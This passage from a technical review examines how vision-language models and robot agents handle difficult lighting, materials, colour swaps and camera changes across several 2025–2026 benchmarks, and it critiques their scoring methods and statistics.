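Qwen3.6 lost more than a third of its score but still did best on the altered images. InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 lost very little, but this is not evidence of robustness, because their scores on the unaltered images were already very low. Both models can interpret pictures in other settings. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, scored 46.7% on spatial questions about clean images of rooms in *SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

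The low scores on the paired test are probably due to the boxes. Across the whole benchmark, InternVL3.5-8B met the 95% standard for 0.5% of boxes, and Molmo2-8B for 0.1%. Molmo2-8B put 49.5% of its points on the target but only 4.4% of its boxes met even a lenient 50% overlap threshold, so it probably has trouble drawing boxes rather than finding objects. Guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, so a score near 10% suggests that the paired test consists mostly of grounding.

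That matters for the Qwen results too. If the paired test uses the same strict standard, an editing model that shifts a cup by three pixels can turn a correct box into a wrong one without making the cup harder to see. The annotators checked alignment before reusing a label, but a shift this small is easy to miss. Editing models can also soften edges or redraw small objects while they change the light. A useful control would be to have the editing model reproduce each photograph without adding difficulty, and ask the questions again. Any drop in score on those copies would come from the editing itself.

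Wu and colleagues also report the paired results only as totals over all the edits, which include added clutter as well as changes to light and texture. The benchmark's cleanest comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the loss came from lighting.

### Scores by light and surface

The scores for each type come from the whole benchmark. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on difficult images, not how much its accuracy fell compared with easy ones. The number at the end of most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

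| Model | Over, global | Over, local | Under, global | Under, local | Dark | Low contrast | Complex texture | Transparent | Mirror-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 34.5 | 57.7 | 38.4 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 44.0 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.6 | 66.6 | 46.6 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 57.6 | 59.9 | 49.0 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.2 | 64.5 | 50.3 | 58.0 | 64.7 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 42.2 |
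| Qwen3.5-4B | 42.6 | 66.4 | 45.9 | 50.8 | 59.4 | 59.1 | 61.5 | 47.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.0 | 66.6 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 60.3 | 41.6 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5 | 71.3 | 60.1 | 56.7 | 65.3 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.8 | 71.0 | 55.3 | 59.2 | 66.5 | 69.0 | 64.6 | 60.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59.6 | 70.6 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 63.3 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 60.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 58.8 | 71.3 | 53.4 | 58.0 | 63.7 | 66.6 | 62.6 | 51.8 | 44.6 |
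| InternVL3.5-4B | 27.2 | 59.5 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 41.2 | 44.5 | 27.6 | 13.4 | 28.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 26.5 | 13.6 | 28.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 26.4 | 55.8 | 28.2 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 41.7 | 24.5 | 11.8 | 24.8 |
| Molmo2-4B | 32.1 | 56.7 | 33.8 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 13.6 | 26.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 36.3 | 58.1 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 16.9 | 29.5 |
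| Gemini 3.1 | 45.6 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.4 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 39.1 | 31.1 |

Among the lighting types, every model did best on local overexposure. Among the material types, the Qwen models, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.5 scored lowest on mirror-like surfaces. The types contain different mixes of tasks, so the differences in score may not be due to the lighting or material alone.

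InternVL3.5-8B's scores give a rough idea of the mix of question types for each condition. The model answered 67.9% of the spatial multiple-choice questions correctly but almost never drew an acceptable box. It scored 59.1% on local overexposure and 13.6% on transparent objects, so the overexposed images probably come mostly with multiple-choice questions and the transparent objects mostly with box-drawing questions. Qwen3.5-27B, which is much better at drawing boxes, scored 65.9% on transparent objects.

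### Scores by task

| Model | Spatial relations | Object state | Planning | Marking a place | Marking an object | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.2 | 49.4 | 53.8 | 34.1 | 31.9 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 36.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 71.9 | 68.6 | 99.8 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.6 | 59.6 | 68.8 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.7 | 58.9 | 65.5 | 45.2 | 37.8 | 50.7 |
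| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.1 | 63.3 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 44.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 79.0 | 62.9 | 92.9 | 50.3 | 42.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.3 | 67.1 | 68.8 | 54.7 | 45.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.1 | 67.1 | 81.1 | 52.1 | 39.7 | 55.8 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 65.2 | 41.1 | 46.2 | 32.5 | 13.6 | 32.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.9 | 41.5 | 50.3 | 33.9 | 12.8 | 32.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 67.6 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 29.5 | 9.2 | 29.9 |
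| Molmo2-4B | 62.9 | 40.3 | 44.5 | 36.7 | 12.8 | 31.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 63.6 | 39.2 | 54.3 | 36.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.0 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 47.0 | 33.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.3 | 38.9 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 30.5 | 46.2 |

Wu and colleagues compared the four factors within each task, which partly corrects for the different mix of tasks under each factor. Accuracy was generally lowest under geometry for marking places, marking objects and answering spatial questions. They conclude that material and lighting more often hurt recognition and the reading of object states. In planning, several models coped fairly well with geometry but did worse under material or viewpoint.

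The scores for individual types partly support the finding about geometry. Qwen3.5-27B scored 65.9% on transparent objects but only 27.6% on stacked ones. InternVL3.5-8B, however, scored about the same on both (13.6% and 12.4%), so both types probably rely heavily on boxes. Not every geometry type is hard, since Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.9% on partly blocked objects, higher than on any material type.

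The finding about recognition is harder to check because the benchmark has no separate recognition task. To mark "the blue cup", a model must recognise the cup and place the mark accurately, so a wrong mark could come from a failure at either step.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 scored below most of the Qwen models, partly because the scoring required tight boxes. With a required overlap of 50%, GPT-5.5 got 80.3% of boxes right and Qwen3.5-27B got 83.1%. At 95%, they got 15.0% and 34.3%. GPT-5.5 therefore found the objects nearly as often but drew looser boxes, which would do no harm in many robot tasks.

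All the models also had to answer within 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. A model that reasons at length can reach that limit before it gives an answer. This may have lowered Gemini 3.1's scores, since Gemini-3.1-Pro outscored every Qwen model on both clean and dark images in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. But GPT-5.5 scored highest of all the models on spatial relations and lowest on object states, and both tasks are multiple-choice. The limit could produce that pattern only if questions about object states led to longer reasoning. Rerunning the test with a higher limit would easily show whether it affected the scores.

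The planning scores look odd for another reason. Qwen3-VL-30B got 99.8% right, while Qwen3-VL-8B got 64.2%. Near-perfect planning from poor images is implausible when the 30B model answered only 71.9% of the spatial questions correctly. The wording or order of the options may give the answers away. A run without images would help test this, but Wu and colleagues don't report one.

### Repairing the image with StressDART

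Wu and colleagues also tested StressDART, a three-step method for recovering lost accuracy without retraining the model. First, a VLM receives the image and the question and identifies the main source of difficulty, such as underexposure. Next, an image-editing model makes a matching repair, such as brightening a dark scene, recovering detail in a highlight or zooming in on a small object. If a repair looks unsafe, it leaves the image alone or changes it only slightly. Finally, a VLM answers the question using the original image, the repaired version and the diagnosis.

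Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 49.0% with Qwen3-VL-4B in the first and last steps. Using only the repaired image gave 48.9%, so adding the original hardly helped on average. Some answers changed from right to wrong because the edit altered something important or the diagnosis was mistaken.

The gain may not carry over fully to real photographs, because Qwen-Image-Edit made the repairs and also helped create the difficult images. An editing model may be unusually good at undoing its own changes, and the researchers don't report separate gains for edited and unedited photographs.

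The method also requires a lot of computation. The repairs took about 150 GPU-hours, or at least 75 seconds per question even if they covered the whole benchmark. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 49.7% without repairs, so moving up one model size achieved slightly more than the repairs did.

Naming what is wrong with an image seems to do little by itself to improve a model's accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave ten models the type and severity of the problem, average accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +1.4 points. They also had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite identify the problem before answering. It recognised low light every time, but its accuracy across all the problems fell from 48.8% to 47.0%. In one case it described the image as extremely dark, then reported faint outlines of the ceiling light and smoke detector mentioned in the question, although the correct answer was that the image didn't contain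 them.

Repairing images can help, as low-light enhancement did in DarkQA, but the benefit varies with the questions. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) cleaned up altered images before giving them to GPT-5.1. Accuracy rose by two to three points on one set of questions about relations between objects and fell slightly on another.

### Bent pictures and dark pictures

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested many more kinds of change, but on general image questions rather than robot scenes. It applied 49 alterations, most at three strengths, and compared nine models in its main analysis. The table shows either the average loss or the range across models on 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

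| Alteration | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Brightness cut to a tenth | 1.6 |
| Colour removed | 3.2 |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.2 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 |
| Image turned upside down | 10.3 |
| Strong elastic warping | 23 to 29 |
| Strong upsampling (enlarging by interpolation) | 26 to 34 |

An appendix reports a larger loss from darkening for the Qwen models, 4.0 points, but they still lost 7.0 points under mild glass blur. *VLM-RobustBench* later expanded to 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

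Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how vision encoders cut an image into patches. Warping and glass blur disturb the arrangement of pixels within a patch, while darkening preserves it. This explanation fits most of the table, but inverting the colours also leaves every edge in place and still lowers scores by ten points, so the colours themselves must matter too. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test that models can answer more often without the images, inversion lowered scores by only 1.4 points.

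Spatial structure matters more than brightness in both this ranking and RoboStressBench, but the kind of structure differs. In RoboStressBench the difficulty is in the room itself, such as a pile of plates, whereas in VLM-RobustBench the room stays the same and software bends or resamples the picture. A household robot encounters piles of plates every day but almost never encounters elastic warping. Shin and colleagues found that a quarter-turn of the picture cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on questions about relations from 89.8% to 58.8%, but such a turn can also change the right answer, because "left of" becomes "above" or "below".

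Darkening causes a larger loss on spatial questions about rooms. Zhou and colleagues reconstructed real rooms in 3D and rendered each view with nine kinds of damage. Low light and haze hurt performance most, while lens distortion and overexposure hurt it least.

| | Clean | Low light | Overexposed | Lens distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 42.5 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 63.1 | 51.2 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
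| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1 | 36.1 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.9 | 33.4 | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| People | 80.4 | 51.7 | 55.8 | 67.0 |

Without any image, GPT-5.4 scored 35.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33.5%. Low light therefore left GPT-5.4 with about half of its improvement from images, and Qwen3-VL-8B with about a sixth.

Differences in noise and darkness probably explain much of the disagreement. Saxena and colleagues only scaled the brightness. Zhou and colleagues cut the light to between 1/200 and 1/333 of its original level, between the two darkest levels of DarkQA, and then added camera sensor noise. Their lens distortion was also much gentler than strong elastic warping. There is no common scale for comparing the severity of darkening and warping, so each ranking depends partly on the strengths the researchers chose.

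Zhou and colleagues' results also support the link between poor light and worse recognition. Across the nine kinds of image damage, accuracy fell most on questions about whether an object was present and how many there were, and least on questions about how far the camera had moved between two views. Training helped, but mostly by teaching the task. Training on clean images alone raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in low light from 36.1% to 58.3%, and including damaged images raised it only to 59.2%.

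## The colour-swap test: do spatial answers follow position or colour?

In May 2026 Wang and Gao tested whether colour can make a VLM answer spatial questions wrongly even when every object is clearly visible. They swapped the colours of objects in simple computer-generated scenes, kept the layout the same, and counted how often the model changed its answers. It changed 41.0% of its answers to questions about distance. Wang and Gao took this as evidence that the model relies on colour where it should rely on position, but the questions name the objects by colour, so swapping the colours often changes the correct answer too.

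### Fifty scenes in three versions

Each scene has a handful of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a flat floor, in up to eight colours. A virtual camera moves around them and records 16 frames. Wang and Gao picked 50 scenes with at least four combinations of colour and shape and rendered each one three times. The first version is the original. In the second, every object stays where it is but takes another object's colour. In the third, every object keeps its colour but moves to another object's place. The camera path, shapes and sizes are the same in all three versions.

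The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then answered about nine questions per scene, worded the same way for all three versions. Some asked about distance, such as "Which is closer to the magenta cube: the purple sphere or the cyan cube?" Others were yes-no questions about direction, such as whether the yellow cylinder is to the left of the red one. Wang and Gao counted how often each answer differed from the model's own answer for the original scene.

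| Questions | Answers changed by colour swap (%) | Answers changed by position swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 41.0 | 48.6 |
| Left, right, in front, behind | 3.5 | 7.3 |

They reason that a colour swap doesn't move any objects, so a model that locates "the magenta cube" by its position should almost never change its answer.

The results may not be for the released version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table labels the model as a baseline, which elsewhere in the paper means a copy fine-tuned on questions from the same generator.

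### One picture, two expected answers

Suppose three cubes of equal size stand in a line, and the question is "Which is closer to the magenta cube, the purple or the cyan one?"

| Version | Cube at 0 | Cube at 1 | Cube at 3 | Magenta to purple | Magenta to cyan | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Magenta | Purple | Cyan | 1 | 3 | Purple |
| Colours swapped | Cyan | Magenta | Purple | 2 | 1 | Cyan |

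Swapping the colours changes the correct answer even though no object moves, because "the magenta cube" now refers to a different cube. Wang and Gao kept the wording the same and compared the new answer only with the old one, so a model that answered both versions correctly would count as swayed by colour.

Moving the magenta cube to 1, the purple one to 3 and the cyan one to 0 produces exactly the same picture as swapping the colours. The model receives only the picture and can't distinguish repainted cubes from moved ones, so it makes no sense to expect its answer to stay the same after one change but not the other.

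A perfect model would often change its answers after a colour swap. For three equal cubes at random positions, the correct answer changes in two thirds of swaps on average, and in larger scenes it should change in closer to half. A model that guessed at random would also change about half of its answers. The observed 41.0% is therefore compatible with good spatial reasoning, with guessing and with much in between. Measuring accuracy on each version, with the correct answers updated after the swap, would distinguish these possibilities.

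Another problem is that most of the real scenes mix shapes. If the purple sphere turns cyan and a cube turns purple, the scene no longer contains a purple sphere. With three shapes assigned at random and no repeated colours, a phrase like "the purple sphere" still matches an object after the swap only about a third of the time. Otherwise the model has to choose between the object with the right colour and the one with the right shape. Its choice may show whether it gives more weight to colour or shape, but that has little to do with position.

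The simplest fix would be to recolour only objects that the question doesn't mention. The wording and the correct answer would then stay the same, so any change in the model's answer would be due to colour. A tester could also rewrite the question to match the repainted cubes. In the example, it would become "Which is closer to the cyan cube, the magenta or the purple one?", and the correct choice would still be the cube at 1. Turning the images grey would not work, because the question identifies the cubes by colour.

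### Left-right answers that barely moved

The position swap avoids these problems because each object keeps its colour and shape when it moves, so every phrase still refers to something. It also produced the experiment's most informative number, the 7.3% on questions about direction.

Wang and Gao list 0% as the expected rate of changed answers for both swaps on these questions, which can't be right for the position swap. If the yellow cylinder is to the left of the red one and the two trade places, the answer has to change from yes to no. When objects move at random, the correct answer should change at least half the time. The model changed its answer in only 7.3% of cases, so on at least 43% of the questions it must have been wrong about one of the two scenes. Its average accuracy across the two versions was therefore at most about 79%, and may have been much lower.

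The model may have answered "yes" nearly every time, or "no" nearly every time. Its answers would then barely change with the scene, so the 3.5% after the colour swap is not evidence of robustness to colour. The questions may also be unclear. The correct answer depends on the view in the first frame, but left and right can reverse as the camera moves around the objects, and the example question doesn't say which frame to use. Either way, the result suggests that the model made little use of the layout on these questions, and there is no sign that it used colour instead.

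### What probes find inside the model

Wang and Gao also looked for colour and position in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each part of the input at each layer. A common tool for this is a linear probe, a formula that predicts a property from an activation by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results. If the formula works on scenes outside its training data, the activations contain the property in a simple form, though the model may not use it.

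They ran their probes on 1,000 scenes. At layer 17 of 28, the results were as follows.

| Property | Result | Result without any information |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, eight options | 51% correct | 12.5% |
| Shape | 100% correct | 25% |
| Position along the x axis | R² of −0.09 | 0 |
| Position along the z axis | R² of 0.28 | 0 |

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always guessing the average position. The main text describes colour as almost perfectly readable, but 51% is well short of that. The shape baseline also looks slightly off, because the generator uses three shapes, not four.

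The results for colour and position are not fully comparable because Wang and Gao used linear probes only for position. For colour and shape, they found the five most similar activations and took the most common label. The two position coordinates are also odd choices for a probe. They follow the axes of the simulated room, so if the camera starts from a different side in each scene, the images don't show which way the x axis points. In the published scene descriptions, z is the height of an object's centre, which is 0.4 for every small object, 0.6 for every medium one and 0.8 for every large one. If the probe used the same axis, its R² of 0.28 measures how well it could predict object size, though Wang and Gao attribute the result to depth cues.

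Colour accounted for 11.86% of the variation in the activations, shape for 0.88% and position for 0.085%, which makes colour's share about 140 times that of position. In InternVL3-8B the ratio was 23. A small but consistent difference can still decide an answer, so these shares don't measure influence. The figure for position is probably too low, because it comes from probe directions that failed to predict x, after any overlap with colour was removed.

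The better evidence comes from removing colour and shape from the model's activations. Before that, objects that were close together in the room were no more likely than others to have similar activations (a correlation of 0.01). After the researchers removed 23 directions associated with colour and shape, the correlation rose to 0.61, and colour could no longer be read above chance. So the model did have a rough map of the scene, but differences in colour and shape had obscured it in the researchers' measurement. This result doesn't show whether those differences also kept the model from using the map.

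In *SpatialProbe*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 18 open VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and tested relations such as left or right and near or far rather than coordinates. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect is 100, the probes scored between 84 and 94 on position, while the models' own answers scored 51. They then altered the activations to indicate a different position. For questions about which object was above the other, the answers followed this edit 37 points more often than they followed a random edit of the same size. The models therefore contain information about position and use it, but their answers reflect only part of it.

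Yang and colleagues also found that a shortcut other than colour, height in the image, competes with the cubes' actual positions. When the upper of two cubes also appeared higher in the image, the models were right 90.0% of the time. When it appeared lower, they were right only 34.8% of the time, although the probes could still read the true relation in at least 81% of cases. Unlike the colour swap, this comparison uses correct answers, so it shows that a misleading cue overrides information about position.

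The same gap between probe results and model answers exists for colour. In the coloured-block test from the first section, a probe on Qwen3.5-27B's activations recovered every count for 65.0% of the solid objects, while the model itself answered every count correctly for 3.0%.

### Training the model to keep neighbours together

Wang and Gao's remedy is to make the layout more prominent in the activations. During fine-tuning they remove the colour and shape directions and penalise the model if objects that are close together in the room have very different activations. For each pair of objects i and j, they compute a weight from the positions x, and then a penalty R from the remaining activations h:

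W_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2τ²)

R = Σ W_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here τ is half the median distance between objects. For the cubes at 0, 1 and 3, the distances are 1, 2 and 3, so τ is 1 and the weights are 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. If all three activations are equally far apart, the penalty is 0.25. If their spacing matches that of the cubes, it falls to 0.09. The numerator is the Dirichlet energy. Training minimises the usual language loss plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

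The fine-tuning took 500 steps on 2,988 synthetic examples and adjusted only a small set of weights added to the middle layers. Wang and Gao then tested the models on two existing sets of spatial questions. VSI-Bench uses videos of indoor scenes, and MindCube gives only a few partial views.

| Model | Test | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VSI-Bench | 29.3 | 35.6 |
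| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MindCube | 41.3 | 48.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | VSI-Bench | 36.7 | 42.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | MindCube | 45.2 | 51.7 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved most on the easier questions about relative direction (from 47.9% to 60.0%) and did not improve at counting objects. When the penalty was based on distances in the flat image instead of the room, the score on VSI-Bench was 28.7%, so the gain seems to depend on the three-dimensional layout.

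The gain is uncertain for two reasons. The tables don't include results for the models before fine-tuning, so part of the gain could come from repairing damage done by ordinary fine-tuning. The paper also gives conflicting values for λ. The appendix lists 0.3 for the main Qwen2.5-VL-7B results, but in the comparison of different λ values, 0.3 gives only 29.5% on VSI-Bench and the 35.6% appears at 3. The gain is probably somewhat inflated if the researchers chose 3 because it scored best on VSI-Bench itself, and there was hardly any gain if they used 0.3. At λ = 9, the score dropped to 28.6%, below ordinary fine-tuning.

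### Texture against shape

Researchers tested texture against shape before they tested colour against position. In the standard test, software combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock, and a person or model identifies what the image shows. Shape bias is the share of answers that name the shape, out of those that name either the shape or the texture. It is about 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, an older image classifier.

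*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) ran the test on a wide range of VLMs. On multiple-choice questions, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, between the classifier and people. Much of this bias came from the vision encoders. CLIP ViT-L/14, which many of the models used, scores about 60% without a language model. Of 11 VLMs compared with their own encoders, only four had a significantly different shape bias, two higher and two lower. Asking for the shape or the texture in the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%.

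*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language can also have an effect earlier, during training. In that study, image classifiers trained with language guidance relied more on shape than standard ones did.

Later work has made the percentages harder to interpret. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the images are also hard to make out. When 88 people tried to name the textures, their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for a new set of images that Kim and colleagues built. The texture also fills the background of the standard images, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025)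 found that masking it there raised the shape bias of ordinary models about as much as special training had.

A matching task avoids the ratio. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) showed models an abstract shape and asked which of three others was identical. Guessing would score 33%, and people scored 100%.

| Model | White on black | Random plain colours | Random textures | Random textures, shape rotated |
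|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-vision | 99 | 99 | 84 | 77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 78 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97 | 97 | 73 | 63 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94 | 95 | 67 | 61 |

Changing the plain colours of the shape and its background made almost no difference, but changing their textures lowered these models' scores by 15 to 27 points, probably in part because the models had trouble finding the shape's outline. Qwen2-VL-72B fell to 74% even when the shape was solid black and only the background had a texture. These models are now old, but the result is still a reason not to treat colour and texture as one kind of change.

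*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author as the 2024 study, compares position and colour in newer models. The researchers put two objects side by side and asked for the left or the right one. The four models they report in most detail, from the Gemma 4, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3.5 families, chose the requested object at least 99.8% of the time. In another test, the researchers overlaid three objects, one in each colour channel of the image. With a neutral question, the models named the green one most often (47% to 61% of the time), as people did (71%). Asking for a particular channel changed how often the models named its object by less than nine percentage points.

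An object in the blue channel of a mixed picture is much harder to pick out than a blue cube, so the test is weak evidence about how VLMs handle ordinary colour names. But the side-by-side result shows that VLMs can follow position almost perfectly when asked about position in a simple layout. So the poor answers in Wang and Gao's scenes must have a narrower cause than an inability to use position, such as the moving camera, the third dimension or the way the questions name the objects.

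## RoboView-Bias: one grasping task in 141 colours

Whereas Wang and Gao used colour swaps to test answers to questions, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboView-Bias*, repainted an object and counted how often a simulated robot arm could still grasp it. They also moved the camera and concluded that viewpoint matters most, that robots do best with vivid colours, and that a change of viewpoint amplifies the effect of colour. Their main measure counts random variation as bias, which undermines some of these conclusions more than others.

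### One change at a time

The scene contains a small solid object and a yellow box. Each test varies one visual factor and keeps the others at a baseline. The baseline colour is red.

- Colour: 141 colours from the list of names that web pages use.
- Camera pose: 21 positions in three rings above the workspace.
- Camera angle: the original view and eight small rotations, up to 6 degrees.
- Distance: the original camera position and eight steps further back.

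The researchers repeated each setting with four starting positions, four shapes and three wordings of the same instruction, changing only one of these at a time. They ran each setting five times in each of the resulting eleven contexts, which count the baseline once in each list. The published percentages fit this count. For example, one agent's 68.89% across distances is 341 successes in 495 trials (9 distances × 11 contexts × 5 runs).

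GPT-4o first checked whether a person could clearly identify the object and the box in each image. If it flagged more than 5% of a batch, the researchers moved objects or dropped settings and tried again. People then reviewed the images to the same standard. The check caught some camera positions that made the blocks look like flat shapes. Hidden objects are therefore an unlikely cause of failure, but some colours may still stand out from the table better than others.

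### Two agents with a VLM and one VLA

The first agent comes from *MOKA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) and uses a VLM as a planner. The VLM breaks the instruction into steps and writes a short description of each object needed. A detector, Grounding DINO, looks for an object matching the description, and another program traces its outline. The software then draws numbered points on the object, the VLM picks the one to grasp, and a depth camera supplies that point's position in the room.

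The second agent, SimpleAgent, has a VLM and a few fixed rules for moving the arm, but no separate detector. Both agents ran with two VLMs, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o.

The third is π0, a VLA and the predecessor of π0.5. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 350 demonstrations of the task. These varied the object's position, its shape and the wording, but not the colour or the camera, so most of the colours and viewpoints in the test were new to it.

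| Agent | Colour | Camera pose | Camera angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOKA, Qwen-VL-Max | 22.92 | 38.10 | 56.16 | 68.89 |
| MOKA, GPT-4o | 23.92 | 68.23 | 71.72 | 70.51 |
| SimpleAgent, Qwen-VL-Max | 47.83 | 38.10 | 12.93 | 34.55 |
| SimpleAgent, GPT-4o | 23.00 | 1.56 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| π0 | 53.87 | 30.22 | 57.78 | 44.24 |

MOKA with Qwen-VL-Max succeeded in 22.92% of trials across the colours, but in 68.89% when the object stayed red and only the distance changed. This suggests that many of the other colours were much harder for MOKA than red.

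The gap may also come partly from the two tests using different cameras, since the angle and distance changes applied to both a front camera and one at the top left. SimpleAgent with GPT-4o succeeded in 23% of the colour trials but in none of the camera-angle trials, although the nine angles include the original view. If both tests shared that view, red would have to be one of this agent's worst colours, which would contradict the researchers' finding that vivid colours such as red do best. MOKA's score on red objects in the colour test would show how much of its gap comes from colour.

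GPT-4o, which controlled SimpleAgent, could identify the objects in nearly all the images when it checked them. SimpleAgent's score of zero therefore probably came from trouble locating the object precisely or from the movement rules.

### A coefficient that rises as success falls

Liu and colleagues summarise each factor with a bias coefficient, which is the standard deviation of the success rates divided by their mean:

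CV(V | c) = σ[SR(v, c)] / (μ[SR(v, c)] + ε)

SR(v, c) is the success rate for one value v of the factor, such as one colour, in context c. The standard deviation σ and the mean μ are computed across all values of the factor, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The final coefficient is the average over the contexts.

The coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it rises when a robot's success rates fall by the same amount for every colour. Suppose a robot succeeds 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% of the time with four colours. The standard deviation is 11.2 points and the mean is 55%, so the coefficient is 20%. If a weaker gripper lowers every rate by 30 points, the standard deviation stays the same, but the coefficient rises to 45%.

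Chance has a larger effect. With five runs per colour in each context, the measured success rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. If the true rate is p for every colour and the runs are independent, the measured rates still have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/5). Dividing by p gives the coefficient that chance alone would produce:

√((1 − p)/(5p))

At p = 0.54, the standard deviation is 22 points and the coefficient of variation is √(0.46/2.70), or about 41%. The reported figure for π0 across colours is 37.63%, so a robot insensitive to colour could have scored as high. Testing more colours would not reduce this noise, which comes from the small number of runs per colour.

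The next table gives the reported coefficient for each factor, with the chance value in brackets. It leaves out SimpleAgent with GPT-4o, which almost never succeeded outside the colour test.

| Agent | Colour | Camera pose | Camera angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOKA, Qwen-VL-Max | 139 (82) | 92 (57) | 49 (40) | 35 (30) |
| MOKA, GPT-4o | 135 (80) | 40 (31) | 28 (28) | 29 (29) |
| SimpleAgent, Qwen-VL-Max | 107 (47) | 96 (57) | 197 (116) | 93 (62) |
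| π0 | 38 (41) | 85 (68) | 37 (38) | 53 (50) |

π0's coefficients for colour, angle and distance are almost exactly what chance would produce, as are those of MOKA with GPT-4o for angle and distance. The colour coefficients of MOKA and SimpleAgent are far above chance, and so are most of their camera-pose coefficients.

The calculation assumes that success is equally likely in every context, which is probably wrong, since a cylinder, for example, may be harder to grasp than a cube. Such differences usually raise the chance value, although a context in which the robot always fails adds zero to the average and lowers it. If MOKA succeeded 4% of the time in half of the contexts and 42% in the other half, chance alone would produce a coefficient of about 136%. But MOKA did well on average in these contexts when the object was red, so near-total failure in half of them would suggest a problem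 with the other colours.

Five runs are few by the field's standards. *RoboLab* (2026) estimates that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when success is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials to draw conclusions about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a similar number for real robots, and quotes a warning from the Toyota Research Institute's robot-learning team that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

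In the web's colour list, aqua and cyan are the same colour, as are fuchsia and magenta. If the benchmark kept both names in a pair, any difference in success between them is due to chance, so the data may already contain a direct check on chance variation. Subtracting the chance variance before taking the square root would also give a fairer coefficient.

### Vivid colours and grey ones

All the agents succeeded less often with grey, white and other weakly saturated objects than with vivid ones such as red. This finding depends less on the coefficient, because it compares averages over groups of colours. Each colour has 55 runs across the contexts. At a success rate of 54%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for a single colour's average and about 2 points for the average of a group of ten colours.

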